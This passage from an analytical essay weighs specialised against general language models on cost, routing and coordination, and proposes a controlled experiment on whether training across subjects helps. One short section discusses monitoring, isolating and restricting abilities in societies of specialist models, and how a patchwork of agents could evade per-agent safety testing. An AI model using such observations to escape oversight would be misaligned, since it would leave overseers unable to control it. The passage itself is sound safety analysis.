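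expected cost = cost per attempt + (1 − success rate) × cost of a failure

If a misfiled email costs $1, the specialist's expected cost is $0.01 + 0.05 × $1, or $0.06.

| Job | Required success rate | Cost of a failure | Specialist | Generalist | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting emails | 90% | $1 | $0.06 | $0.22 | Specialist |
| Checking invoices | 90% | $20 | $1.01 | $0.60 | Generalist |
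| Flagging drug interactions | 97% | $300 | $15.01 | $6.20 | Generalist |
| Approving large payments | 99.9% | $10,000 | $500.01 | $200.20 | Neither |

The specialist meets the required rate for invoices, but the generalist is cheaper overall because it makes fewer mistakes. Their expected costs are equal when a failure costs $6.33, the 19-cent price difference divided by the 3-point difference in failure rate. Neither model is good enough for large payments.

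Suppose the generalist's whole 3-point lead comes from links between subjects. The connectedness hypothesis would then be true for these jobs, but the specialist would still be the better choice for emails, because the value of the lead depends on the job. A specialist's commercial success is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

The table leaves out the cost of building the specialised model. If that is $50,000, the saving of 16 cents per email covers it after about 310,000 emails. Published comparisons often leave out this cost too. For example, in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted instructions to each model on a banking benchmark and, in one setup, sent difficult cases to a larger model. His costs exclude developers' time.

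The formula simplifies one from *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025), which also puts a price on delay. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies should usually buy the strongest model available. On hard mathematics questions, models that reason at length cost 10 to 100 times as much as others, but they were the better buy once a mistake cost more than 1 cent or 20 cents (the paper gives both figures). A mistake that takes someone five minutes to fix at $15 an hour costs $1.25. Zellinger and Thomson calculate that a wrong medical diagnosis costs about $333, but this counts only malpractice payments and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue.

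Their advice assumes that the cheaper model makes more mistakes. This was true of the general models they compared, but a specialist can be both cheaper and more accurate.

For jobs where a failure is obvious and the model can try again, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost per attempt by the success rate. By this measure, a correct answer costs about 1.05 cents from the specialist and 20.4 cents from the generalist. This assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but a model that lacks a fact will probably fail again. Among models from 2024 and early 2025, Erol and colleagues found small ones most cost-effective for simple arithmetic, large ones for questions that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for hard mathematics. The result for knowledge fits the earlier evidence that recall of rare facts depends heavily on size.

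### An investment firm and a legal benchmark

The investment firm Bridgewater had a threshold of this kind. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026) describes six reading tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a professional investor. The firm's investors wanted at least 80% accuracy before they would trust a system in their daily work. The best general model tested reached 78.2%, even with carefully written instructions. Bridgewater's researchers then trained Qwen3-235B, an open general model, on examples whose disputed labels the firm's experts had checked. Its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 84.7%, and the trained model cost about a fourteenth as much per task as the best general model.

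Bridgewater and Thinking Machines ran this evaluation themselves, and Thinking Machines provides the training service that Bridgewater used. Like most specialised models, Bridgewater's had broad training first. The general models probably failed because they had no access to Bridgewater's private judgement of what is worth reading. More training on public text, in any subject, would not have supplied that judgement.

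In a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic, Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) suggest that such private knowledge could give a specialist a more lasting advantage. Specialists for whole professions, they write, have tended to fall behind newer general models. Their example is a legal model, and the original figures come from Fireworks, a company that sells model training:

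| System | Legal tasks fully completed, out of 100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 with legal training | 15 | $84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | $954 |
| GLM 5.1 with Claude Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 |

The differences in completed tasks are small enough to be chance. The cost difference is too large for that, since the specialist matched Opus 4.7 for less than a tenth of the price. Yet every system failed at least 82 of the 100 tasks, so matching a leading model was not enough for a firm that needs finished legal work. The tie was also brief, because Anthropic had released a new Opus model with a higher score only days before the results appeared, according to Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor.

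### Aircraft speed and rising standards

The AI researcher Colin Raffel thinks language models may follow the same path as passenger aircraft. In *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026), he retells a story from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, and in the mid-1960s Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner, with the 747 a lower priority. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747. Supersonic aircraft were possible, but halving Atlantic crossing times wasn't worth the expense and noise.

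Raffel cites Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of training leading models grows about fivefold a year, while the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. If both trends continued for two years, training a leading model would cost 25 times as much as it does now, but matching today's performance would take an eighth of the computation. Buyers who are satisfied with today's models would have little reason to pay for the new ones. Raffel asks whether a model needs to settle Erdős conjectures to suggest a taco recipe, and he suspects that "big enough" is a lot smaller than the current leading models.

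He argues for smaller models, which need not be specialised. A small general model might also be enough for the recipe. The comparison with aircraft works best for jobs whose standard doesn't change, such as a recipe or an invoice.

In competitive work, the success rate a specialised model needs can rise as the best available model improves. If attackers use a stronger model to search a bank's software for flaws, a specialised defensive model that was good enough last year may no longer be. In investing, Bridgewater's 80% threshold might not last if rival firms had systems that were right 95% of the time. Developers in such fields have to keep improving their specialised models, and may find it cheapest to start again from each new general model.

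### Specialists taught from a knowledge graph

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) propose replacing ever-larger general models with many small specialised ones. Their goal is what they call domain-specific superintelligence, meaning better-than-human performance within one field. One reason is that running a popular model can use more energy than training it. They also believe language models reason deeply only in subjects like mathematics and programming, which already have formal rules. They want to give other fields a similar structure, such as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things.

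*Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025) describes QwQ-Med-3, a model specialised in medicine. To create its training data, a program follows a path through a medical knowledge graph, for example from diabetes to kidney disease to anaemia. One language model turns the path into a multiple-choice question about a patient, and another writes out the reasoning that leads along the path to the answer. The team trained QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 24,000 of these questions. The resulting model beat leading general models in all 15 categories of a new medical test.

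The test probably favours the specialist, QwQ-Med-3, because the questions come from new paths through the same graph, and its training had already covered the format and many of the underlying facts. On outside medical tests, Dedhia and colleagues report gains over the model they started from, which is a more modest claim.

This specialist also depended on general models at every stage. QwQ-32B is a general reasoning model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the questions, and a stronger reasoning model supplied the worked solutions. Better general models could therefore produce better specialists. Specialists might stop depending on general models once a field has enough good teaching material, but this experiment doesn't show that.

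The Princeton proposal's training method explicitly teaches links within a field. For links between fields, Belova and colleagues propose "societies" of specialised models. For example, a coordinating model would split a question about a collapsed building into a legal part and an engineering part, send each to the right specialist and combine the answers. The engineering model could also query a physics model. Belova and colleagues argue that if such a society outperformed human experts in every field, a single general intelligence might be unnecessary.

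### Generality as a speciality

Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that general intelligence could consist of many coordinated services, but he expects large general models to remain. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he argues that they will become one kind of specialist among others, used for understanding requests, keeping track of context and directing smaller models.

His economic argument is that training computation grows roughly with the square of model size. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. Those 10,000 models would have 50 trillion parameters in total, 100 times as many as the single large one.

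Some of that room would hold repeated material, because every specialised model needs grammar and basic arithmetic. But even if this filled half of each small model, the collection would still have 50 times as much room for distinct knowledge. This is a strong argument if larger models are better mainly because they store more, but it leaves out what developers would lose if chemistry in one model could no longer help another model learn pharmacology.

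Drexler acknowledges that specialised models have other drawbacks. Someone has to choose the fields, prepare the data and recognise each model's limits, and people who know a field rarely know how to train a network. He expects AI assistants to make both this work and coordination easier.

### What a coordinator has to know

The simplest coordinator is a router, a program that reads each request and chooses one model to answer it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested routers on 20 models with about 7 billion parameters each. No model was best at everything. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores for different ways of choosing among them:

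| Way of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 48.8% |
| The best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| The best router | 71.9% |
| The best model for each test | 73.1% |
| A model that gets the question right, if there is one | 91.6% |

The best router scored within about a point of always using the best model for each test. Recognising that a question is about mathematics or code is evidently easy, and a coordinator that does only this needs little general knowledge. But choosing the best model for each test gained only 5 points over using the best single model throughout. Most of the 20 models were general, so choosing among true specialists might gain more.

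The remaining 18 points depend on knowing which model will get a particular question right, and routers are bad at this. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five differed by an average of only 0.22 points, and even the best setups scored 11 to 29 points below a perfect choice of model for each question. Lu and colleagues conclude that the routers mostly learn which models are strong overall. In one set of nine models, questions that at most three models could answer made up 14% of the total but 65% of the shortfall. Ten times as much training data and larger, more thoroughly trained routers together added only 1.24 points on average.

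Some of the shortfall could be luck, since one of many models may guess correctly. But when Lu and colleagues took the majority result of ten answers per question, the score for choosing models perfectly fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%.

Another approach is to have a small model answer first and pass the question to a stronger model if its answer seems unreliable. This works only if the small model can detect its own mistakes. In Zellinger and Thomson's tests, Llama 3.1 405B was the best first model even though it made more mistakes than a 70-billion-parameter Llama, because it was better at detecting its own mistakes. It also graded the answers in the experiment, which may have helped it slightly. With the other first models, if delay cost nothing, going straight to the stronger model was generally better once a mistake cost more than 10 cents.

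Requests that cross subjects are harder, because the coordinator has to break them into parts and combine the results. In *SciOrch* (2026), a coordinator with 4 billion parameters couldn't produce valid breakdowns of science questions, so the researchers used one with 8 billion. The "experts" it directed were 16 commercial general models. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) reports that another 8-billion-parameter coordinator beat GPT-5 on a very hard exam at the same budget, but it could call GPT-5 as a tool. These results show that a small model can direct larger ones, but not that specialists can replace a generalist.

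*Maestro* (2026) is better evidence for the Princeton plan. It combines a 4-billion-parameter coordinator with five experts of 4 to 9 billion parameters, including one for charts and one for medicine, and reports that this system matches or beats leading closed models. The coordinator calls one expert at each step, which may be easier than breaking down the whole task in advance. However, some of the experts are small general models, so this system has breadth in several places too.

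Errors can also build up when a question needs several specialists. If three specialists and the coordinator are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are right in only about 81% of cases. A system can therefore fall below the required success rate even when every specialist meets it.

The coordinator therefore needs more general ability for some requests than for others. Sending a tax question to a tax model takes very little. For the collapsed building, the coordinator has to identify that corrosion chemistry might be relevant, send a useful question about it and handle conflicting answers from two experts. It doesn't need a chemist's detailed knowledge, so the system may still save a lot of space, but it needs enough knowledge of each field to detect when that field is relevant. Belova and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of building a coordinator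 that doesn't itself need resource-intensive general intelligence.

Asking every specialised model would avoid having to choose among them, but at 1 cent each, asking 1,000 of them would cost $10 per question. It also might not produce an idea like Swanson's about fish oil, because something would still have to combine the outputs of the nutrition and circulation models.

A mixture of small and large models may be cheaper than either alone. *Exstill* cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues (2025) that small models could handle 40 to 70% of the calls that three agent systems made to large ones, with large models handling the rest. A 7-billion-parameter model would be 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

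### Fewer dangerous abilities

Safety is another reason to prefer a specialist that is merely good enough. A model that checks invoices doesn't need knowledge of how to culture a virus, and if it lacks that knowledge, nobody can extract it. Drexler adds that a system of separate specialists lets developers isolate, monitor and restrict particular abilities. They could also filter what the coordinator learns and give it access only to selected specialists.

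Evidence from data filtering supports part of this argument, because models trained without a dangerous subject could reconstruct little of it. But most specialised models are general models with extra training, and training a model further on invoices doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of virology. The safety benefit applies to models that never learned the dangerous subject. Some specialised models are also dangerous because of their speciality. The Princeton group's own examples include a biochemistry model for drug companies, and knowledge of how to make a safe drug overlaps with knowledge of how to make a poison.

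Combining harmless specialists can create new risks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents with complementary skills. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical study, adds that better coordination alone could change what a group can do. Testing each agent separately would miss that change. Drexler similarly argues that a coordinator could direct enormous resources while having few abilities of its own. The safety argument is therefore strongest for a specialist that works alone, and weaker for a group of specialists designed to do everything a general model can.

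### The case for breadth in science

The astrophysicist Shirley Ho argues that science needs much broader models. In *Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026), she describes specialised successes such as AlphaFold as "fragmented genius". She argues that the same laws of nature apply across the boundaries between university departments. Conservation of energy, for example, applies to a star and to the flow of air over a wing. She wants a model that learns from telescopes, medical scanners, simulations and other sources as well as text, so that progress in one science can help another.

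Ho's evidence comes from small tests and some medium-sized ones in fluid dynamics. Pre-training on simulations of biological fluids or oceans improved a model's performance on other fluids, such as those in aerodynamics and astrophysics. This is evidence of useful transfer between disciplines, but all these systems involve flowing fluids and obey related equations. It fits the weak form of the connectedness hypothesis, but we learn little from it about transfer between distant subjects such as genetics and geology. Ho writes that researchers still have to work out how to measure such transfer rigorously. She also recommends adding the fields most likely to help with a few central problems, so her plan doesn't require every subject to help every other.

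Her strongest argument is that some uses of a model can't be specified in advance. A company can set a required success rate for sorting emails because it knows what a correct result looks like, but a scientist looking for an unexpected connection can't know beforehand which fields will matter or what success rate would be enough. A specialised model could pass every test in its own field and still miss the discovery, and nobody would record this as a failure. The worked example can't put a value on that loss, so a calculation based only on known jobs will undervalue breadth.

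A society of specialists might also find the connection without having all the breadth inside one network, if its coordinator had enough knowledge to look for it. Ho's suggested test compares a model pre-trained on one field and fine-tuned on another with a model trained on the second field alone, using the same total amount of computation. But like OpenAI's Python experiments, this comparison would also count benefits that any rich data would bring.

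## What experiment would separate the explanations?

Most experiments so far varied either the subjects in the training text or the size of the model, and few controlled for the benefits that any rich text brings. A better test would vary both and include such controls. Researchers could train models of several sizes from scratch on every combination of a few subjects and measure how much the additional subjects help at each size.

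### Every combination of four subjects

Suppose the subjects are mathematics, chemistry, medicine and law. Chemistry and medicine are closely related, law has little in common with either, and mathematics is the most likely to help with the others. The researchers collect 50 billion tokens of text on each subject. The four subjects form 15 combinations: four single subjects, six pairs, four triples and the full set. Training a new model on each combination at four sizes (300 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 10 billion parameters) takes 60 runs.

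The amount of text on a subject must never change. A law specialist trains on 50 billion tokens of law, and the generalist trains on the same 50 billion plus 150 billion on the other subjects. The researchers then test every model on unseen text and exam questions. For subject j and models with N parameters, the breadth gain is

G_j(N) = specialist's loss on j − generalist's loss on j

A positive gain means the other subjects helped. A gain of 0.05, for example, means the generalist typically gives the right token about 5% more probability.

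Exam scores are less informative for small models, which often do little better than guessing. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand small models to study how well small runs predict larger ones. On programming tests, the small models' accuracy was almost useless for predicting which training text would work better for a larger model. The probability the small models gave to correct answers predicted the better text about 80% of the time, so researchers should measure that probability as well as accuracy.

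Training on every combination also shows which subject is responsible for a gain. Eight of the 15 combinations include law. Four of these also include chemistry, and the other four are the same combinations without it. The average difference in loss on law across these four pairs is the effect of adding chemistry. Researchers also need to measure the effect of law on chemistry, because help may not be mutual. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no correlation (−0.11), across 774 training experiments with different languages, between how much one language helped another and how much the second helped the first.

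### Predictions

| Explanation | Breadth gain | Change as models grow | Effect of which subjects are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectedness | Positive for most pairs | Grows | Large |
| Storage | Zero or negative | Rises towards zero | Small |
| Shared machinery | Positive | May grow | Small, since any rich text helps about equally |
| Parallel effort | About zero | None | None |

The connectedness row describes the middle form of the hypothesis, with the added assumption that help between subjects grows with model size. The weak form requires a positive gain for only some pairs. Under the storage explanation, a specialist does at least as well as a generalist of the same size because it can use its whole network for one subject. Under the parallel-effort explanation, the gain disappears because each subject gets the same text whether or not the model also learns other subjects.

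The storage and parallel-effort explanations both predict a gain near zero in large models, but the specialists' own results can help separate them. If larger law specialists outperform smaller ones trained on the same 50 billion tokens, extra work by developers can't be the reason.

### Gains that grow because competition fades

A growing breadth gain is not enough to establish connectedness. The closest precedent for this experiment comes from Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They trained models on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and code, first separately and then in seven pairs. In their formula, the gain from training on a pair is

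gain = C − A/N^α − B/D^β

C is the largest possible benefit from training on the two kinds of data together, and D is the total number of tokens. The other two terms measure competition between them, which shrinks as models and datasets grow. For speech and text, the formula predicted that the gain would turn positive at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens, and a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens did show a positive gain. But C is a constant, so in this formula the gain grows only because competition shrinks.

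Longpre and colleagues fitted a similar formula for a model that learns K languages from D tokens of each:

L = E + A × K^0.11/N^α + B × K^−0.04/D^β

Going from one language to four raises the size term by 16%, because the languages share the model's limited capacity, and lowers the data term by 5%, because of transfer between them. The breadth gain is positive only if the data term is more than about three times the size term. As the parameter count N increases, the size term shrinks, so the gain rises from negative to positive and then levels off, even though the transfer between languages stays the same.

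If subjects behaved like this, a positive gain would show that breadth helps, but it wouldn't establish the strong form, in which subjects help one another more in larger models. To test the strong form, researchers need a comparison model in which subjects compete just as much for capacity.

### Two control texts

The ordinary-text control replaces the other three subjects with 150 billion tokens of novels, travel writing, sports reports and similar material. This text takes up the network's capacity and exercises general skills, but has little to do with any of the four subjects. A generalist's advantage over this control is therefore a good estimate of specific help, which is what T measures.

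The structured-data control replaces the other subjects with sequences that contain no knowledge of the world, such as the matched brackets described earlier. It measures how much of the gain doesn't depend on such knowledge.

The type of structured data used as a control matters a great deal. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models on artificial data before ordinary training. At 3 billion parameters, brackets raised average test scores by 1.3 points. Patterns from cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to a fixed rule, raised them by 1.2, but training on removing duplicates from a list lowered them by 7.2. If researchers used that last task as their control, almost any real subject would look helpful by comparison.

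Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the gains to practice at finding a particular item earlier in a sequence, rather than to anything like grammar. On one collection of text, the average gain from brackets was 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.6 at 7 billion, so researchers should run the control at every size. They should also run it separately for each subject, because the gain fell to 0.2 points when the later training text was all code and mathematics.

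Artificial data would make up three quarters of the training tokens in the new experiment, compared with about 5% in most of the runs by Hu and colleagues. They found that too much bracket training harms small models, so researchers should try several amounts and compare the generalist with the best result.

### An invented example

These invented figures show the loss on medicine for each training text and model size:

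| Training text | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine only | 2.60 | 2.40 | 2.25 | 2.15 |
| Medicine and structured data | 2.59 | 2.38 | 2.22 | 2.12 |
| Medicine and ordinary text | 2.63 | 2.39 | 2.21 | 2.09 |
| All four subjects | 2.62 | 2.37 | 2.17 | 2.02 |
| **Breadth gain** | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| **Gain over ordinary text** | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

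At 10 billion parameters, the breadth gain is 0.13. Ordinary text would have produced 0.06 of this, which supports the shared-machinery explanation. The other 0.07 comes from the content of mathematics, chemistry and law. Because this part grows with model size, it supports the first claim of the strong form. If the generalist had only matched the ordinary-text control, shared machinery would explain the whole gain. If the breadth gain had risen from −0.08 to −0.01, storage would be the better explanation.

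The pairs would then show which subjects help. Suppose that, in the largest models, adding only chemistry lowers the loss on medicine by 0.09, while adding only mathematics lowers it by 0.03 and only law by 0.02. Each subject adds 50 billion tokens, so the difference must come from the content of the text. If 50 billion tokens of ordinary text lower the loss by 0.03, only chemistry helps more than ordinary text does. That would support the weak form. The middle form requires most of the 12 effects of one subject on another to be larger than the effect of ordinary text.

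### Cost

All 60 runs take about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, a little under a quarter of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. This estimate counts six operations per parameter for each training token. Each of the four subjects has 50 billion tokens and appears in eight of the 15 combinations, so the runs at each model size use 4 × 8 × 50 billion, or 1.6 trillion, tokens. The four sizes add up to 14.3 billion parameters. The largest generalist, with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, takes 1.2 × 10²² operations.

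Controls for every subject and size, including a 50-billion-token ordinary-text control for the pairs, add 48 runs and bring the total to about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly 215,000 chip-hours if an Nvidia H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Magnusson and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, used about 820,000 H100 hours for their models, so a well-funded research institute could run the experiment.

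Test scores vary by chance between runs, so the experiment needs repeated runs, which add to its cost. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores can have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between runs that differ only in their random starting values and the order of the text. At that level, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, enough to hide a breadth gain of 1 point. Averaging over four matched pairs reduces this to 1.4 points. Researchers can repeat the small runs cheaply, because the two smallest sizes account for only 9% of the cost.

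A fractional design leaves out some combinations. Training only the four specialists and the generalist at four sizes takes 20 runs, but these can't show which subject helps. Adding the six pairs brings the total to 44. The savings are much larger with eight subjects, where the single subjects, pairs and full set would take 148 runs instead of the 1,020 needed for every combination. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) gives a formula that predicts the loss on one subject from model size, total tokens and each subject's share of the text, which could help to estimate the results for the omitted combinations.

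*Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024) describes a method that needs even less compute, which trains separate models on different parts of the data and averages their parameters. This is useful for choosing training text but unsuitable here. The models have already had general training, so none is a true specialist. Chemistry also can't help a model learn medicine if the models trained on each subject are combined only after training.

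### Total computation and repeated text

The generalist trains on four times as many tokens as the specialist, so it also uses four times as much computation. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a similar problem in studies of images and text, where adding another source changed both the proportions of the data and the total amount. The ordinary-text control solves this by training on as many tokens as the generalist.

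Another useful comparison is with a specialist trained on 200 billion tokens of fresh medical text. If the generalist still did better on medicine, that would be strong evidence that breadth supplies something more medical text doesn't. If the specialist did better, other subjects might still help, but less than the same amount of medical text.

Few subjects have that much good text, so researchers may be tempted to repeat what they have. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the damage from repetition grows faster than the number of repeats and is worse for larger models. Specialists trained on repeated text would therefore fall further behind as they grew. The breadth gain would then increase with model size, as the connectedness hypothesis predicts, even if subjects had no links.

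Mixing in other text can also hide the damage from repeating a scarce text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports, from over 2,000 training runs, that models could use a scarce text 15 to 20 times if the rest of the mixture was fresh, compared with the usual limit of about four for a single source. The main experiments used German as the scarce text and English as the fresh text, but the same pattern appeared with mathematics and web pages. The fresh text keeps the model from memorising the scarce text. A generalist could gain from this even if it learned nothing relevant from the other subjects.

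The safest rule is to use every text once. Where that isn't possible, the ordinary-text control should repeat the medical text exactly as often as the generalist does. The number of passes for each specialist should depend on its size, because *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that larger models should make fewer passes over a fixed amount of text. Giving every specialist the same number would put the large ones at a disadvantage.

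Training on a less selective collection may also be better than repeating a more selective one. After 30 billion training tokens, Sedova and colleagues got a loss of 2.33 on high-quality text when they trained on roughly the best tenth of a web collection, and 2.80 when they repeated the best hundredth.

### Leakage, quality and training settings

Texts on one subject also contain material from others. Court judgments on negligence describe injuries and treatments, so a generalist trained on law also gets some extra medical text. Part of its apparent gain from breadth would then come from that extra text. The filtering studies had the same problem.

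Researchers could remove stray medical passages from the law text, but this might also remove the links they are looking for. In Nayak and Varshney's theory, texts that combine two skills allow a model to connect them. A ruling on a drug patent, for example, brings medical content into the law text but may also link medicine to law. Training one set of models with such passages and another without them would show how much the passages matter.

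Each subject should also have the same proportions of textbooks, research articles and web pages. If the chemistry text came from textbooks and the law text from standard contracts, chemistry might look more helpful because its text was better written.

Each training mixture needs its own tuning, because settings chosen for the generalist could handicap the specialists and make breadth appear to help. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a slight change in the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters, changed which of two versions of a web collection was better.

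Wang and colleagues also offer a method that takes less compute. They trained small models with a very low learning rate, and the results ranked 23 datasets in nearly the same order as results from larger, carefully tuned models. This method could help researchers choose text for the experiment, but a ranking doesn't measure the size of the breadth gain.

### From small models to large ones

Small models are a useful but imperfect guide to larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that when one of two datasets produced the better model at 150 million parameters, it also did so at 1 billion about 80% of the time. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that models do better than chance on some tests only after a large amount of training computation.

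Repetition is one reason why predictions from short trial runs fail. A trial may use a scarce text once, while the full run uses it 16 times. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) shrank the datasets along with the training run to keep the number of repeats the same. They used a trial with a sixteenth of the tokens to predict the best share of web text for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. The prediction was off by 0.10, compared with 0.85 when they didn't match the repeats.

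Matching repeats can't reveal an effect that appears only in larger models. If speech and text had been two of the subjects, an experiment that stopped at 10 billion parameters would probably have found competition, because they were predicted to stop competing only at 28 billion. A breadth gain that stays near zero up to 10 billion parameters would therefore count against connectedness at those sizes, but wouldn't rule it out in leading models. Models this small may also fail to show benefits that depend on long written reasoning.

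### What open models already allow

The DataDecide models are the best existing resource for a first look. Magnusson and colleagues trained them on 25 datasets at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three runs of each, and released all 1,050. One dataset, Dolma, comes in a version without code and another without code or mathematics. Testing these models on law or medicine would show whether removing code makes them worse at those subjects. Comparing the two reduced versions gives an estimate of what mathematics adds when code is absent.

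Every model of a given size trains on the same total number of tokens, so removing code means training on more of everything else, including law. If performance on law still declined, that would be good evidence that code helps with law. An improvement would be harder to interpret, because the additional law text could have caused it. The effect of size is also unclear, because every model trains on 100 tokens per parameter, so larger models also train on more text.

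Hamidieh and colleagues used 30 of these models in their domain-aware scaling laws. Yamaguchi and colleagues released models of up to 7 billion parameters, with and without bracket training, which could help choose the structured-data control.

Neither collection includes specialists in subjects such as medicine or law, so researchers would have to train them. A pilot with the four specialists and one generalist, at 300 million and 1 billion parameters, would take about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a quarter of the computation for the largest generalist in the full experiment.
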